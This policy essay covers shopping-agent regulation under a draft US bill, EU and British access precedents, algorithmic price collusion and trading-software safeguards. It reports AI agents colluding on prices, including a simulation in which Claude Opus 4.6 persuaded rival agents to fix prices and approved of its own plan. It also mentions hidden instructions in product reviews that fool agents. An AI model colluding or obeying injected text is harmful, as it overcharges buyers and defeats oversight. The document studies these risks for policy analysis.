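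The introduced bill has the same title, stated purpose and length as the June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the bill lists the same main parts as the draft: a right to delegate, a duty on platforms to admit registered agents, duties towards users, and a register run by the FTC. The draft also spells out the smaller provisions, which matter too.

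The draft bill covers consumer services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Amazon easily qualifies. Delta carries about 200 million passengers a year, or 17 million a month, so it probably doesn't qualify unless members of its loyalty scheme count as subscribers. The bill could therefore give users' agents access to Amazon without helping the traveller whose agent has trouble at Delta.

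Suppose a customer wants a start-up's agent to buy a suitcase on Amazon for under $150. The start-up must first register with the FTC, which may let it register by attesting that it meets the rules. The FTC or a recognised private certifier has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't make clear whether the agent can shop in the meantime. If it can, it may shop for six months before anyone checks it. Otherwise, the start-up may have to survive that long without access to the biggest shops.

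If a recognised certifier approves an agent, the law presumes that the agent complies with its duties unless someone shows otherwise. No certifier may get most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform, but one that got 45% from each of two providers would still qualify and would have good reason to please both.

The customer then authorises the agent, within limits, and can easily cancel the authorisation. Amazon must provide an interface through which the agent can search and buy on the same terms as the customer. If Amazon's own assistant gets special access, outside agents must get functionally equivalent access.

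While it shops, the agent must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, follow the customer's instructions and reasonable expectations, and not benefit itself at the customer's expense. No contract or form of consent can waive these duties. So the agent can't pick a more expensive suitcase just to earn commission. The draft doesn't ban commission outright, and the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office suggests that providers could still earn money from affiliate links if they don't put their own interests first. They couldn't use customers' data for advertising or profiling, which would significantly limit Meta.

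The agent must also keep a running record of its actions and show it to the customer on request. If a provider breaks the rules, the FTC can remove it from the register or seek fines, with each affected customer counting as a separate violation. FTC penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation, so a fault affecting 1,000 customers could in theory cost the provider more than $50 million.

Amazon could charge the start-up for access beyond a reasonable number of requests, in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk. Suppose each request costs Amazon a hundredth of a cent. Checking the suitcase's price once an hour for a day costs about a quarter of a cent, but checking 1,000 times an hour costs $2.40. If the agent did that for 10,000 customers, Amazon would pay $24,000 a day, so a fee would be fair.

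The draft doesn't specify whether lost advertising revenue counts as a cost. If it does, Amazon could add the $4 it loses on each order to the fee, and customers would lose part of what they gain from using an agent. The start-up could ask the FTC to review the fee, but lawmakers would do better to limit fees to the costs of servers, security and fraud.

### What happens when a platform refuses an agent

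Amazon might refuse to admit the agent because hidden instructions in product reviews can fool it. Under the draft, Amazon must already have filed its security standards with the FTC, which publishes them. It must also tell the start-up why the agent failed and send the FTC a report, which becomes public without its sensitive details. The start-up gets 14 days to fix the problem, though the draft puts that figure in brackets, and Amazon can keep the agent out until the start-up shows that the problem is fixed.

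If the start-up still disagrees, it can appeal to the FTC. The FTC may order Amazon to admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or not supported by the information Amazon submitted. The draft sets no deadline for that decision. A start-up with $1.5 million in the bank that loses $200,000 a month would run out of money in seven and a half months, which could be before it wins its appeal.

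Another clause lets platforms shut out agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud or malicious activity. It doesn't mention notice, time to fix the problem or an appeal, although the start-up could file a general complaint. Amazon might therefore prefer to describe a security problem as fraud. To prevent this, lawmakers could give every refusal the same appeal, with a 60-day limit. They could also let the agent make small purchases while it waits, unless the platform shows an urgent threat.

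### Whether the technology and the FTC are ready

Goodman (2026) argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the bill depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. To catch a disloyal agent, an auditor would want a reliable record of what it did and why. But an AI system's account of its own reasoning isn't reliable, and when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them.

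The draft requires only a record of actions, and existing payment protocols already record what a user allowed and what an agent bought. Goodman's objection has more force against the duty of loyalty. Shoppers weigh price against quality, status and ethics, often without saying so, and an agent's honest mistake about what they want can look just like self-dealing. The FTC could distinguish the two by testing agents with commissions switched on and off, but it would need the capacity to run those tests. The draft requires regular assessments but provides no money for them.

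The deadlines are also in the wrong order. Platforms would have to document their interfaces within 120 days of the law's enactment, but the federal standards agency, NIST, would have 180 days to identify or write the technical standards. The FTC would have a year to write its rules, and the law would take effect after a year even if the rules weren't ready.

As Goodman accepts, none of this has to be fatal if the government can advance the technology. Goodman cites, among other precedents, the 1968 Carterfone decision, which made American telephone companies let customers attach other companies' devices. AT&T responded by requiring these customers to rent a connecting device from it, supposedly to protect the network. In the 1970s regulators replaced that requirement with public technical standards and a register of approved equipment. The AI AGENT Act lets platforms set the security standards,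 within limits, which risks repeating AT&T's response. NIST could write a common test instead.

Goodman also doubts that the FTC is independent enough. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. A president could therefore press the FTC to delay an unfriendly company's registration or tolerate a friendly platform's refusals. There would be less room for favouritism if registration became automatic after a fixed period unless the FTC gave written reasons that a court could review.

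Platforms' main objection is security. Davis Wright Tremaine points to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and notes that nobody has settled how far compulsory access would give attackers new ways in. An interface built for software would let someone who hijacked a popular agent work quickly across many accounts. But agents already use ordinary web pages with the customer's own login, where a platform can hardly tell them from people. A separate interface could give each agent its own limited key, which a platform such as Amazon could cancel without locking out the customer. That would probably be safer than the current arrangement, as long as agents used the interface.

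Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser, which is how Comet works and how Muse has been placing orders. After the August ruling, the provider of such an agent could stay on ordinary web pages and avoid both registration and the duty of loyalty, though platforms might block it. The duties should therefore apply to every commercial shopping agent, however it accesses a shop, with guaranteed access as the reward for registering. The draft is too broad in one way, because it counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers. A hobbyist with a home-made agent would have to register with the FTC to use the interface.

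### What Europe's Digital Markets Act covers

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already requires some large platforms to open up to third parties. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies whose services typically have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The services it covers include Amazon's marketplace and Apple's and Google's phone operating systems.

Two of the DMA's access duties could help buying agents, though neither was written with them in mind. Apple and Google must give other companies access, free of charge, to the phone features that their own services use, so the developer of an outside agent could ask for the same controls that Google's assistant has. Customers can also have a gatekeeper pass their data continuously to a company they choose. But neither duty clearly requires Amazon to accept an order from an agent. A shopper in Lyon could give an agent the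 record of every pair of headphones they had bought on Amazon, and Amazon might still refuse the agent's order for another pair.

Enforcement has been slow as well. Goodman notes that the EU has struggled to enforce interoperability rules against Apple and Meta, which require them to let other companies' products work with their own. In March 2025 the European Commission told Apple in detail how to open iPhone features to other companies' devices, and Apple challenged the decision in court. Citing the DMA, Apple has also withheld some new features from European customers, including one that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac. Requiring a platform to share its features with other companies can therefore leave customers without them.

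### What happened when British banks had to open up

British open banking is a closer precedent for the AI AGENT Act. In 2016 the CMA found that only about 3% of personal customers changed banks in a year. It ordered the nine largest banks to let authorised companies read customers' accounts and start payments if the customer consented. Budgeting apps had often logged in with customers' passwords, much as shopping agents do now, but from January 2018 the banks had to provide a common interface instead.

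Uptake was slow at first. Open Banking Limited, which runs the system, counted 1 million users in January 2020, 7 million in early 2023, 10 million in July 2024 and 15 million in July 2025. The last figure equals more than a quarter of British adults, though it may count some people more than once. Reaching it took seven and a half years in an industry whose products are much alike. Shops, social networks and travel sites differ far more, so the AI AGENT Act's deadline of 120 days looks optimistic.

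High uptake also doesn't prove that banks compete harder. The official switching service handled about a million account moves a year before open banking, and has mostly stayed near that level since. People adopted new services, such as apps that combine several accounts or pay a tax bill directly, without leaving their bank. Shoppers might likewise use outside agents on Amazon without buying less from Amazon.

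Until 2022, customers had to prove their identity to their bank every 90 days to keep an app connected, and app companies complained that many people dropped out. An agent that needed fresh permission from every platform every few weeks would probably lose users in the same way.

Open banking rules also settled who pays when something goes wrong. A bank that refunds an unauthorised payment can recover the money from the company that started the payment, if that company was at fault. Companies that start payments must carry insurance or a similar guarantee. The AI AGENT Act has no such rule. If a registered agent orders ten suitcases instead of one, the customer, the seller, Amazon and the start-up would have to dispute who bears the loss under existing law. The draft only sets up a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing such harm. Congress could adopt the British approach,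 in which the customer is refunded first and the provider then repays whoever gave the refund.

### Restricting companies in order to open a market

The AI AGENT Act is protective because it sets conditions that agents must meet before they can use the new interface. But its purpose is to let more agents into the market, which people usually hope a permissive regime will do. The bill combines the two by limiting both platforms' freedom to refuse agents and agent providers' freedom in how they treat users.

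| | Agent providers have no special duties | Agent providers must register and be loyal |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms may refuse agents | Anyone can offer an agent, but Amazon can block it. This is roughly the US position in late 2026. | Customers get more trustworthy agents, which still can't shop where they want them to. |
| Platforms must admit agents | Every agent gets in, including careless and disloyal ones. | Registered agents get in and owe duties to their users. This is the AI AGENT Act. |

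Amazon would call the bottom row heavy regulation, but a start-up might find it more permissive than the top row, where a single company can keep the start-up out of the country's largest store.

For the smallest providers, however, registration could cost more than the access is worth. Suppose complying with the Act costs a start-up $500,000 a year, and each customer it gains through access to Amazon is worth $20 a year. It would need 25,000 extra customers to break even. If it expected 10,000, it would lose $300,000 a year by registering, so it would not register unless the FTC kept the cost below $200,000.

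## Stopping pricing agents from keeping prices high

A shopper's agent with access to every shop can't find a bargain if they all charge the same high price. Sellers' agents could cause this through algorithmic collusion, in which they keep prices above the competitive level. They could also lower prices, because software makes prices cheaper to set and lets a shop respond quickly when a rival offers a better deal. Collusion and competition are hard to tell apart because both involve watching a rival's price and reacting to it.

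### How prices stay high when nobody has agreed anything

Suppose two sellers offer the same headphones, which cost each seller £10 a pair. In each round, 100 buyers will each pay up to £15 for a pair. A round is the time one seller takes to respond to the other's price. If both sellers charge £15, they split the buyers equally and each earns 50 × £5 = £250 per round.

A seller that drops its price to £14.99 gets all 100 buyers and earns £499. If its rival responds by charging £10 from then on, neither seller earns anything after that, so the choice is between £499 once and £250 in every round. If a seller values each pound in the next round at a fraction *d* of a pound now, the steady income is worth 250 + 250*d* + 250*d*² and so on, which adds up to 250 ÷ (1 − *d*). That is £500 when *d* is one half. Two sellers that both value the next round at least half as much as this one therefore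 keep charging £15 without ever having spoken, which economists call tacit collusion. Buyers pay £500 more in each round than they would at a price of £10.

More sellers make high prices harder to sustain, because each seller gets a smaller share of the profit but could still win every buyer by undercutting the others.

| Number of sellers | What each earns per round at £15 | How much each must value the next round, relative to this one |
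|---|---|---|
| 2 | £250 | 50% |
| 3 | £167 | 67% |
| 5 | £100 | 80% |
| 10 | £50 | 90% |

Even ten sellers could meet this condition fairly easily. A firm that discounts future income by 10% a year values next year's income at 91% of this year's, so the threat of losing it would be enough even if rivals took a year to respond to a price cut. Impatience therefore rarely keeps real prices down. More often, prices stay low because sellers can't see each other's private discounts, don't settle on the same high price, or mistake a slow week for a rival's price cut.

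Pricing agents can remove some of these obstacles, and they make undercutting less tempting. Suppose the 100 buyers arrive evenly over a day. If a seller undercuts its rival and the rival takes a day to notice, the seller gains £249. If the rival's agent responds after a minute, the seller gains about 17p, and the price war that follows costs it £250 a day.

Buyers' agents could push prices down or help keep them high. They can detect a price difference of one penny, so a seller that undercuts its rivals wins customers faster. But sellers may learn to exploit these agents instead. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on preventing collusion between language models, cites work by Affonso on a related danger, in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit shopping agents' biases and shoppers lose out without any agreement between them.

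### What pricing software has done in tests and at petrol stations

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, published by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues in 2020, is the best-known test of whether software can find high prices by itself. Two programs sold competing products in a simulated market. Each used Q-learning, a method that tries prices at random, records the profit that follows and gradually settles on whatever has earned the most. The programs could choose from 15 prices, and their memory covered only the previous round. They couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

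On a scale from 0% (competitive profit) to 100% (monopoly profit), the two programs in the main test reached about 85%. The figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one of the two programs to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both returned to the old price over several rounds. The programs had learned a milder version of the price war in the headphones example.

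In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied pricing software at German petrol stations. They had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's pricing around 2017, such as faster reactions to rivals. Stations may adopt software for reasons that also affect their profits, so they used adoption across each station's whole brand to isolate the software's effect.

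Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Better forecasts of demand, which would be a harmless cause, should also have raised margins at stations with no competitors. In the 2020 working paper, margins in places with two stations didn't change if one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of, say, 8 cents a litre, that is about 2 cents. The rise began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits the idea that the software or its users had to learn.

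Language models can set prices without this kind of training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The agents saw past prices and profits and kept notes for themselves. One set of instructions told them not to undermine profitability, and another reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Neither set mentioned collusion, but both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. A firm could therefore end up with a collusive agent by giving it what looks like ordinary business advice.

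*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine newer language models in markets with two or three sellers and found that some also kept prices above the competitive level.

In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described a more blatant case. In its simulation, competing agents each ran a vending machine at the same location for a year, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Unlike the agents in the other experiments, these could message each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. It then wrote approvingly that its plan had worked.

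### Why the laboratory may exaggerate the danger

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle on their prices, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists slow training as one practical barrier for older algorithms, and the risk that competitors exploit them as another. A firm could train its software in a simulation first, but the real competitors might behave differently. Slow training is much less of a barrier for language models, which reached high prices within 300 rounds.

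Results also depend on the software's design. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that learning programs charged much less when they also took account of what other prices would have earned. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov argue that some apparent collusion is a mistake, because the programs stop experimenting before finding that a lower price would be more profitable. Buyers still overpay, but a firm would have good reason to fix the mistake once it noticed.

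Most experiments also use near-identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the agents in a repeated pricing game. Similar agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. When some agents were more patient than others, this fell to 10%, and when they had unequal access to data, it fell to 7%. Adding more agents also broke up the collusion. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one didn't, because the smaller one tended to follow the larger one's prices. So buyers can't count on differences between agents to protect them, particularly if most sellers in a market rent the same software.

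Laboratory markets usually exclude new competitors as well. If two sellers charge £15 for headphones that cost them £10, a third with the same costs could charge £12, sell 100 pairs and earn £200 in its first round. The threat of a price war or the cost of setting up a shop might keep it out, but few experiments include either.

Andon Labs' simulation is exaggerated in other ways. A sensible company wouldn't tell its agent to do whatever it takes, and Claude sometimes seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation. The petrol study is harder to dismiss because real drivers paid the prices. But petrol is unusually well suited to collusion, since stations sell nearly the same product, have few local rivals and must report price changes to a public database. The evidence is good enough to expect collusion in some similar markets, but it doesn't show how common collusion is among the millions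 of products sold online.

### When high prices break the law

Whether the £15 price is legal depends mainly on how the sellers arrived at it. If the two headphone sellers agree on it over lunch and use software to maintain it, they have formed an ordinary cartel. Two online poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the deal. In 2016 the CMA fined Trod £163,371, while GB eye avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

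The agents in the vending-machine simulation also made a deal, though no person agreed to it. A court could plausibly treat such a deal as an agreement between the firms, since the law already lets software form contracts for its users. Emails between pricing agents would then be useful evidence, so firms should keep them.

The law is less settled when rivals never talk to each other but all use the same pricing service. The leading example is RealPage, the largest American provider of rent-pricing software for blocks of flats. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products used landlords' confidential data, including new leases and renewal offers, to recommend rents to competing landlords. Sharing this data removes one of the usual obstacles to collusion because it can reveal when a landlord quietly undercuts the others, for example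 by offering a free month's rent that isn't shown on a website.

The department also objected to "guardrails" that overrode the model's normal calculations and tended to push rents up. ProPublica (2025), whose 2022 investigation prompted the first lawsuits, reports that prosecutors claim one landlord raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. That figure doesn't show what rents would have been without the software. RealPage maintains that its use of data has lowered rents and left fewer flats empty.

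RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal the following May (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage can still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a current lease. Before 2023, American authorities had treated data more than three months old as unlikely to cause problems, according to Hogan Lovells' *Proposed DOJ settlement provides guidance on use of competitive information*. A year makes more sense for rents because most American leases last 12 months, so a three-month-old lease still shows what a competitor is charging.

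The settlement also requires that if the software limits how far rents can fall, it limits rises in the same way. Each landlord must set those limits individually, and landlords must be free to reject a recommendation. A monitor will check compliance for three years, a term the department can extend by up to 18 months.

In late September 2026 a court refused to dismiss another case against RealPage, brought by a group of states (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). A federal court has also approved settlements that give renters nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026).

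Using the same software doesn't by itself prove collusion. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that shared a pricing service but weren't accused of pooling confidential information through it. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar claim against hotels in Atlantic City. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) explains that these hotels allegedly gave the service current, private data on prices and occupancy, knew their competitors did the same, and followed its recommendations very often. The ruling only allows the case to proceed. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

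Britain is investigating similar conduct. On 24 February 2026 the CMA opened a case against Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar. The CMA suspects that sensitive information was shared through a hotel data provider, but has reached no view on whether anyone broke the law, according to its *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026). CoStar said it was surprised because companies and governments have used the service for decades, according to HOTELS's *UK watchdog opens probe into three hotel chains and CoStar*. The European Commission is also conducting several algorithmic pricing investigations, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* (2026).

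If two agents learn to charge £15 only by watching each other's public prices, American law generally can't stop them, because it requires an agreement. British law also requires an agreement or a "concerted practice" before the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine firms. But the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) notes that the CMA can also investigate a whole market and fix problems caused by coordination, without showing that the firms had any understanding. It could, for example, change how petrol stations publish prices.

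### What California and New York changed

California and New York both passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025, but California's is much narrower. AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It is illegal to use one as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce someone into adopting the prices it recommends, even without a conspiracy. Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define coercion, and that firms that only use the software are less likely to be charged with it.

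According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier, broader version of the law would have banned supplying such software to two or more firms with the intention that they use it to price similar products. That could have covered a tool that only tells small shops what Amazon charges. The final law mostly makes existing bans easier to enforce, by letting claimants start a case with less evidence of an agreement. A companion law raised the penalties.

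New York's law covers only rented homes, but it doesn't require proof of a conspiracy. It bans landlords from setting rents based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". RealPage sued, and on 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked that part of the law. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws* (Devlin, 2026) explains that the judge considered the recommendations commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects even when software produces it. The state therefore has to show a reasonable fit between the ban and its purpose. Caproni thought RealPage would probably win on that point, though she called the decision a "close call". New York has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

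If that reasoning survives, American lawmakers may find it easier to restrict the confidential data that pricing software uses than the advice it produces. A rule on data can target the information that makes collusion easier while leaving landlords free to take advice based on public rents.

### Banning the use of rivals' confidential data

Of the main remedies, a ban on pooling confidential data interferes least with honest price competition. A landlord can still look up advertised rents and undercut them, but can no longer learn about a competitor's private discount through a shared service. Forecasts may get slightly worse, especially for new buildings with no data of their own. To address this, the RealPage settlement lets forecasts for some new buildings use data from a building with a different owner if it is in a different metropolitan area.

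Extending the ban to public prices would be a mistake. A shop can't match a rival's sale price if it can't see it, so customers would lose some of the discounts that competition brings. But a ban limited to confidential data wouldn't stop petrol stations' software from learning to collude, because petrol prices are public. Lawmakers need another way to prevent collusion in such markets.

### Testing pricing agents before use

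A regulator could put an agent in a simulated market where the competitive price is known and see what it charges. In the headphones market, the regulator could run 1,000 trials against different kinds of rivals, including copies of the same agent. If the price usually settled near £10, the agent would pass. If the price stayed near £15, the provider would have to change the agent.

Testing how an agent responds to a price cut is harder, because an agent that matches a rival's cut may be competing or punishing the rival. Its later behaviour is more informative. The agent looks collusive if it goes back to £15 as soon as its rival does and never cuts its price first, even when it has unsold stock. Some agents that keep prices high would still pass this test. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes recent work in game theory which finds that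 even simple algorithms can raise prices without threatening each other. The test should therefore measure prices as well as punishments.

Regulators also have to test the agent with the instructions the seller will use, since a single sentence made a large difference to GPT-4's prices. Lee and Park found that reading an agent's stated reasoning isn't a sufficient safeguard.

The CMA suggests adding explicit anti-collusion rules to an agent's instructions, but these may not do much. *Institutional AI* tested a written ban on collusion in simulated markets and found that it made no reliable difference. When a separate system monitored the agents and penalised signs of coordination, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. A provider should therefore have to show that its safeguards change prices, not just that they exist.

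Testing wouldn't stop sellers from cutting prices, but it could delay new software and add to small providers' costs. It makes the most sense for pricing services that many competitors use, where one test covers many sellers and a collusive agent would do the most damage. A shop that writes a simple rule to price its own lamps could be exempt.

### Making firms liable for high prices

Another option is to hold sellers liable whenever their agents keep prices above the competitive level, whether or not anyone agreed to it. This would cover all the ways of reaching £15 and give firms a reason to check their own agents. But courts would need to know the competitive price. We can work out that it is £10 in the example only because we know what headphones cost and assume that sellers have no other expenses.

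Sellers often charge similar high prices without colluding. If two hotels double their rates during a festival, they may be colluding, or they may be nearly full. Suppose 5% of 1,000 markets have collusive prices, and a statistical test detects 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The test would flag 45 collusive markets and 95 honest ones, so penalties based on it would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. Firms might respond by avoiding price rises even when goods are scarce, which would lead to shortages, and courts would gradually end up regulating prices.

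The same test would be useful for choosing which markets to investigate. The CMA already screens for algorithmic collusion and offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information about cartels. If an investigation finds that agents caused the high prices, the authority could order changes to the agents and fine only firms that ignore the order. Firms would then know what they had to do before they faced a penalty.

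### Limiting how often prices can change

With only two sellers, limiting agents to one price change a day doesn't come close to making undercutting worthwhile. A headphone seller that undercuts its rival would keep all 100 buyers until the next day and gain £249, instead of the 17p it gains when the rival responds within seconds. But the rival can still start a price war the next morning, which costs the seller £250 a day. The limit might help in markets where sellers are short of cash or expect to close soon, but collusion is already fragile in those markets.

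Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, have had to set prices a day ahead since 2001. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) uses 15 years of price data to show how BP's stations gradually led competitors into a shared weekly pattern of price rises, and margins grew. The rule didn't prevent tacit collusion, and it may have made BP's signals easier to follow by making every station's price public and fixing it for a day.

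Such limits also delay discounts. A grocer with too many strawberries at 4 p.m. would have to wait until morning to mark them down, and some would have gone off by then. Austria avoids this problem for petrol by letting stations cut prices at any time but raise them only once a day. However, this also lets a rival match a price cut within seconds, so the seller that cut first still gains almost nothing.

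## Limiting sudden market failures: what trading rules show

Limits on how often prices can change do little against collusion, but share markets slow or stop trading software because it acts so fast that a fault can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone finds the cause. Programs have traded shares and futures with little human direction for decades, and since 2010 regulators have set increasingly detailed conditions for them in advance. No other market has such a long record of software acting alone under protective rules. The conditions are meant to prevent failures like the two that occurred in 2010 and 2012.

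### How the market ran out of buyers on 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against further falls in shares it owned. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed what followed in a joint report, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

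The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If volume rises to 80,000, it sells 7,200, even if no new buyers have arrived.

High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand at once, so from 2:41 they were selling too. Soon they were passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The rise in volume made the fund company's program sell faster. By 2:45:28 the price had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes, and buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of that morning's level.

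At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. The fund company's program finished at about 2:51, after 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which the company handled partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

The pause didn't protect individual shares. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, had their own safeguards that halted their automated trading when prices moved too far. Many firms stayed out while staff checked whether the data was wrong. Each firm's caution was reasonable, but so many withdrew that some shares had no real buyers. Orders to sell at any price then matched one-cent placeholder bids, which market makers had posted only because they had to quote a price, and other trades went through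 at $100,000 a share.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed. They let smaller price moves stand, so an investor whose shares had sold automatically at half price got nothing back.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied the E-mini trades account by account in *The Flash Crash*, and their early analysis fed into the official report. They conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price ahead of slower traders. They recommend short pauses rather than taxes or limits on fast traders, because they expect slower investors to pay for those. In 2015 American prosecutors pointed to another possible contributor when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders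 that he planned to cancel.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The programs in the flash crash mostly worked as their owners intended, but Knight Capital's failed on 1 August 2012. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

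Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One old function kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 and moved the counter in 2005, but it never deleted the function or tested it again. In late July 2012, a technician installing new software on the router's eight servers missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so an order meant for the new software would start the old function on the missed server.

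From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server sent orders without stopping. Senior staff saw a huge position building up, but Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In doing so, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working properly, which started the old function on those as well.

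In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second, and an automatic block at even 100 times that limit would have stopped the router within two minutes.

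Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent this, since it bore the loss itself. That loss was much larger than the $12 million Knight paid in a settlement the SEC (2013) announced the following year. The case is a reason to worry about relying on liability alone, because a firm can overlook a risk even when it would have to pay for it. But Knight was also already subject to a rule written to prevent this kind of error.

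### The rules and the failures they address

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset financial limit, that have an implausible price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

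A rule that requires controls does little if nobody tries to make them fail. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error in the certificate. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router itself failed. After an earlier mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million, Knight had fixed only that particular fault.

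Trading halts and price bands deal with sudden falls like the one on 6 May 2010. The United States already had market-wide halts, but prices didn't fall far enough that day to trigger them. Within weeks the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% in five minutes. Price bands began to replace these pauses in 2013. They block trades too far from the recent average price, often more than 5% away for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses. Bands can prevent trades at prices like one cent, so exchanges have fewer trades to cancel afterwards.

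A halt also has to cover every place where people trade the same thing. CME could pause trading in the E-mini on its own because the contract traded only there, whereas shares trade on many exchanges. Duffy (2010), then CME's executive chairman, told the Senate two weeks after the crash that rules needed to be consistent across markets.

The EU's rules have applied since January 2018 and cover more of a trading firm's work. The firm must test an algorithm before using it and again after major changes. It must limit the price, size and number of its orders, and have a "kill" function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must be able to slow the flow of orders and halt trading. Proper testing might have exposed Knight's forgotten code, and a kill function would have given its technicians a better option than repairing the router while it traded.

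### What has happened since

Another sudden failure came on 24 August 2015, when American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders couldn't easily tell what the funds were worth while trading in some of those shares was paused. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. The pauses may still have prevented trades at absurd prices in some shares.

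In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's automatic controls prevented most of the damage by blocking $255 billion of the order. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss it after seeing only the first 18 lines, and it prevented none of the damage.

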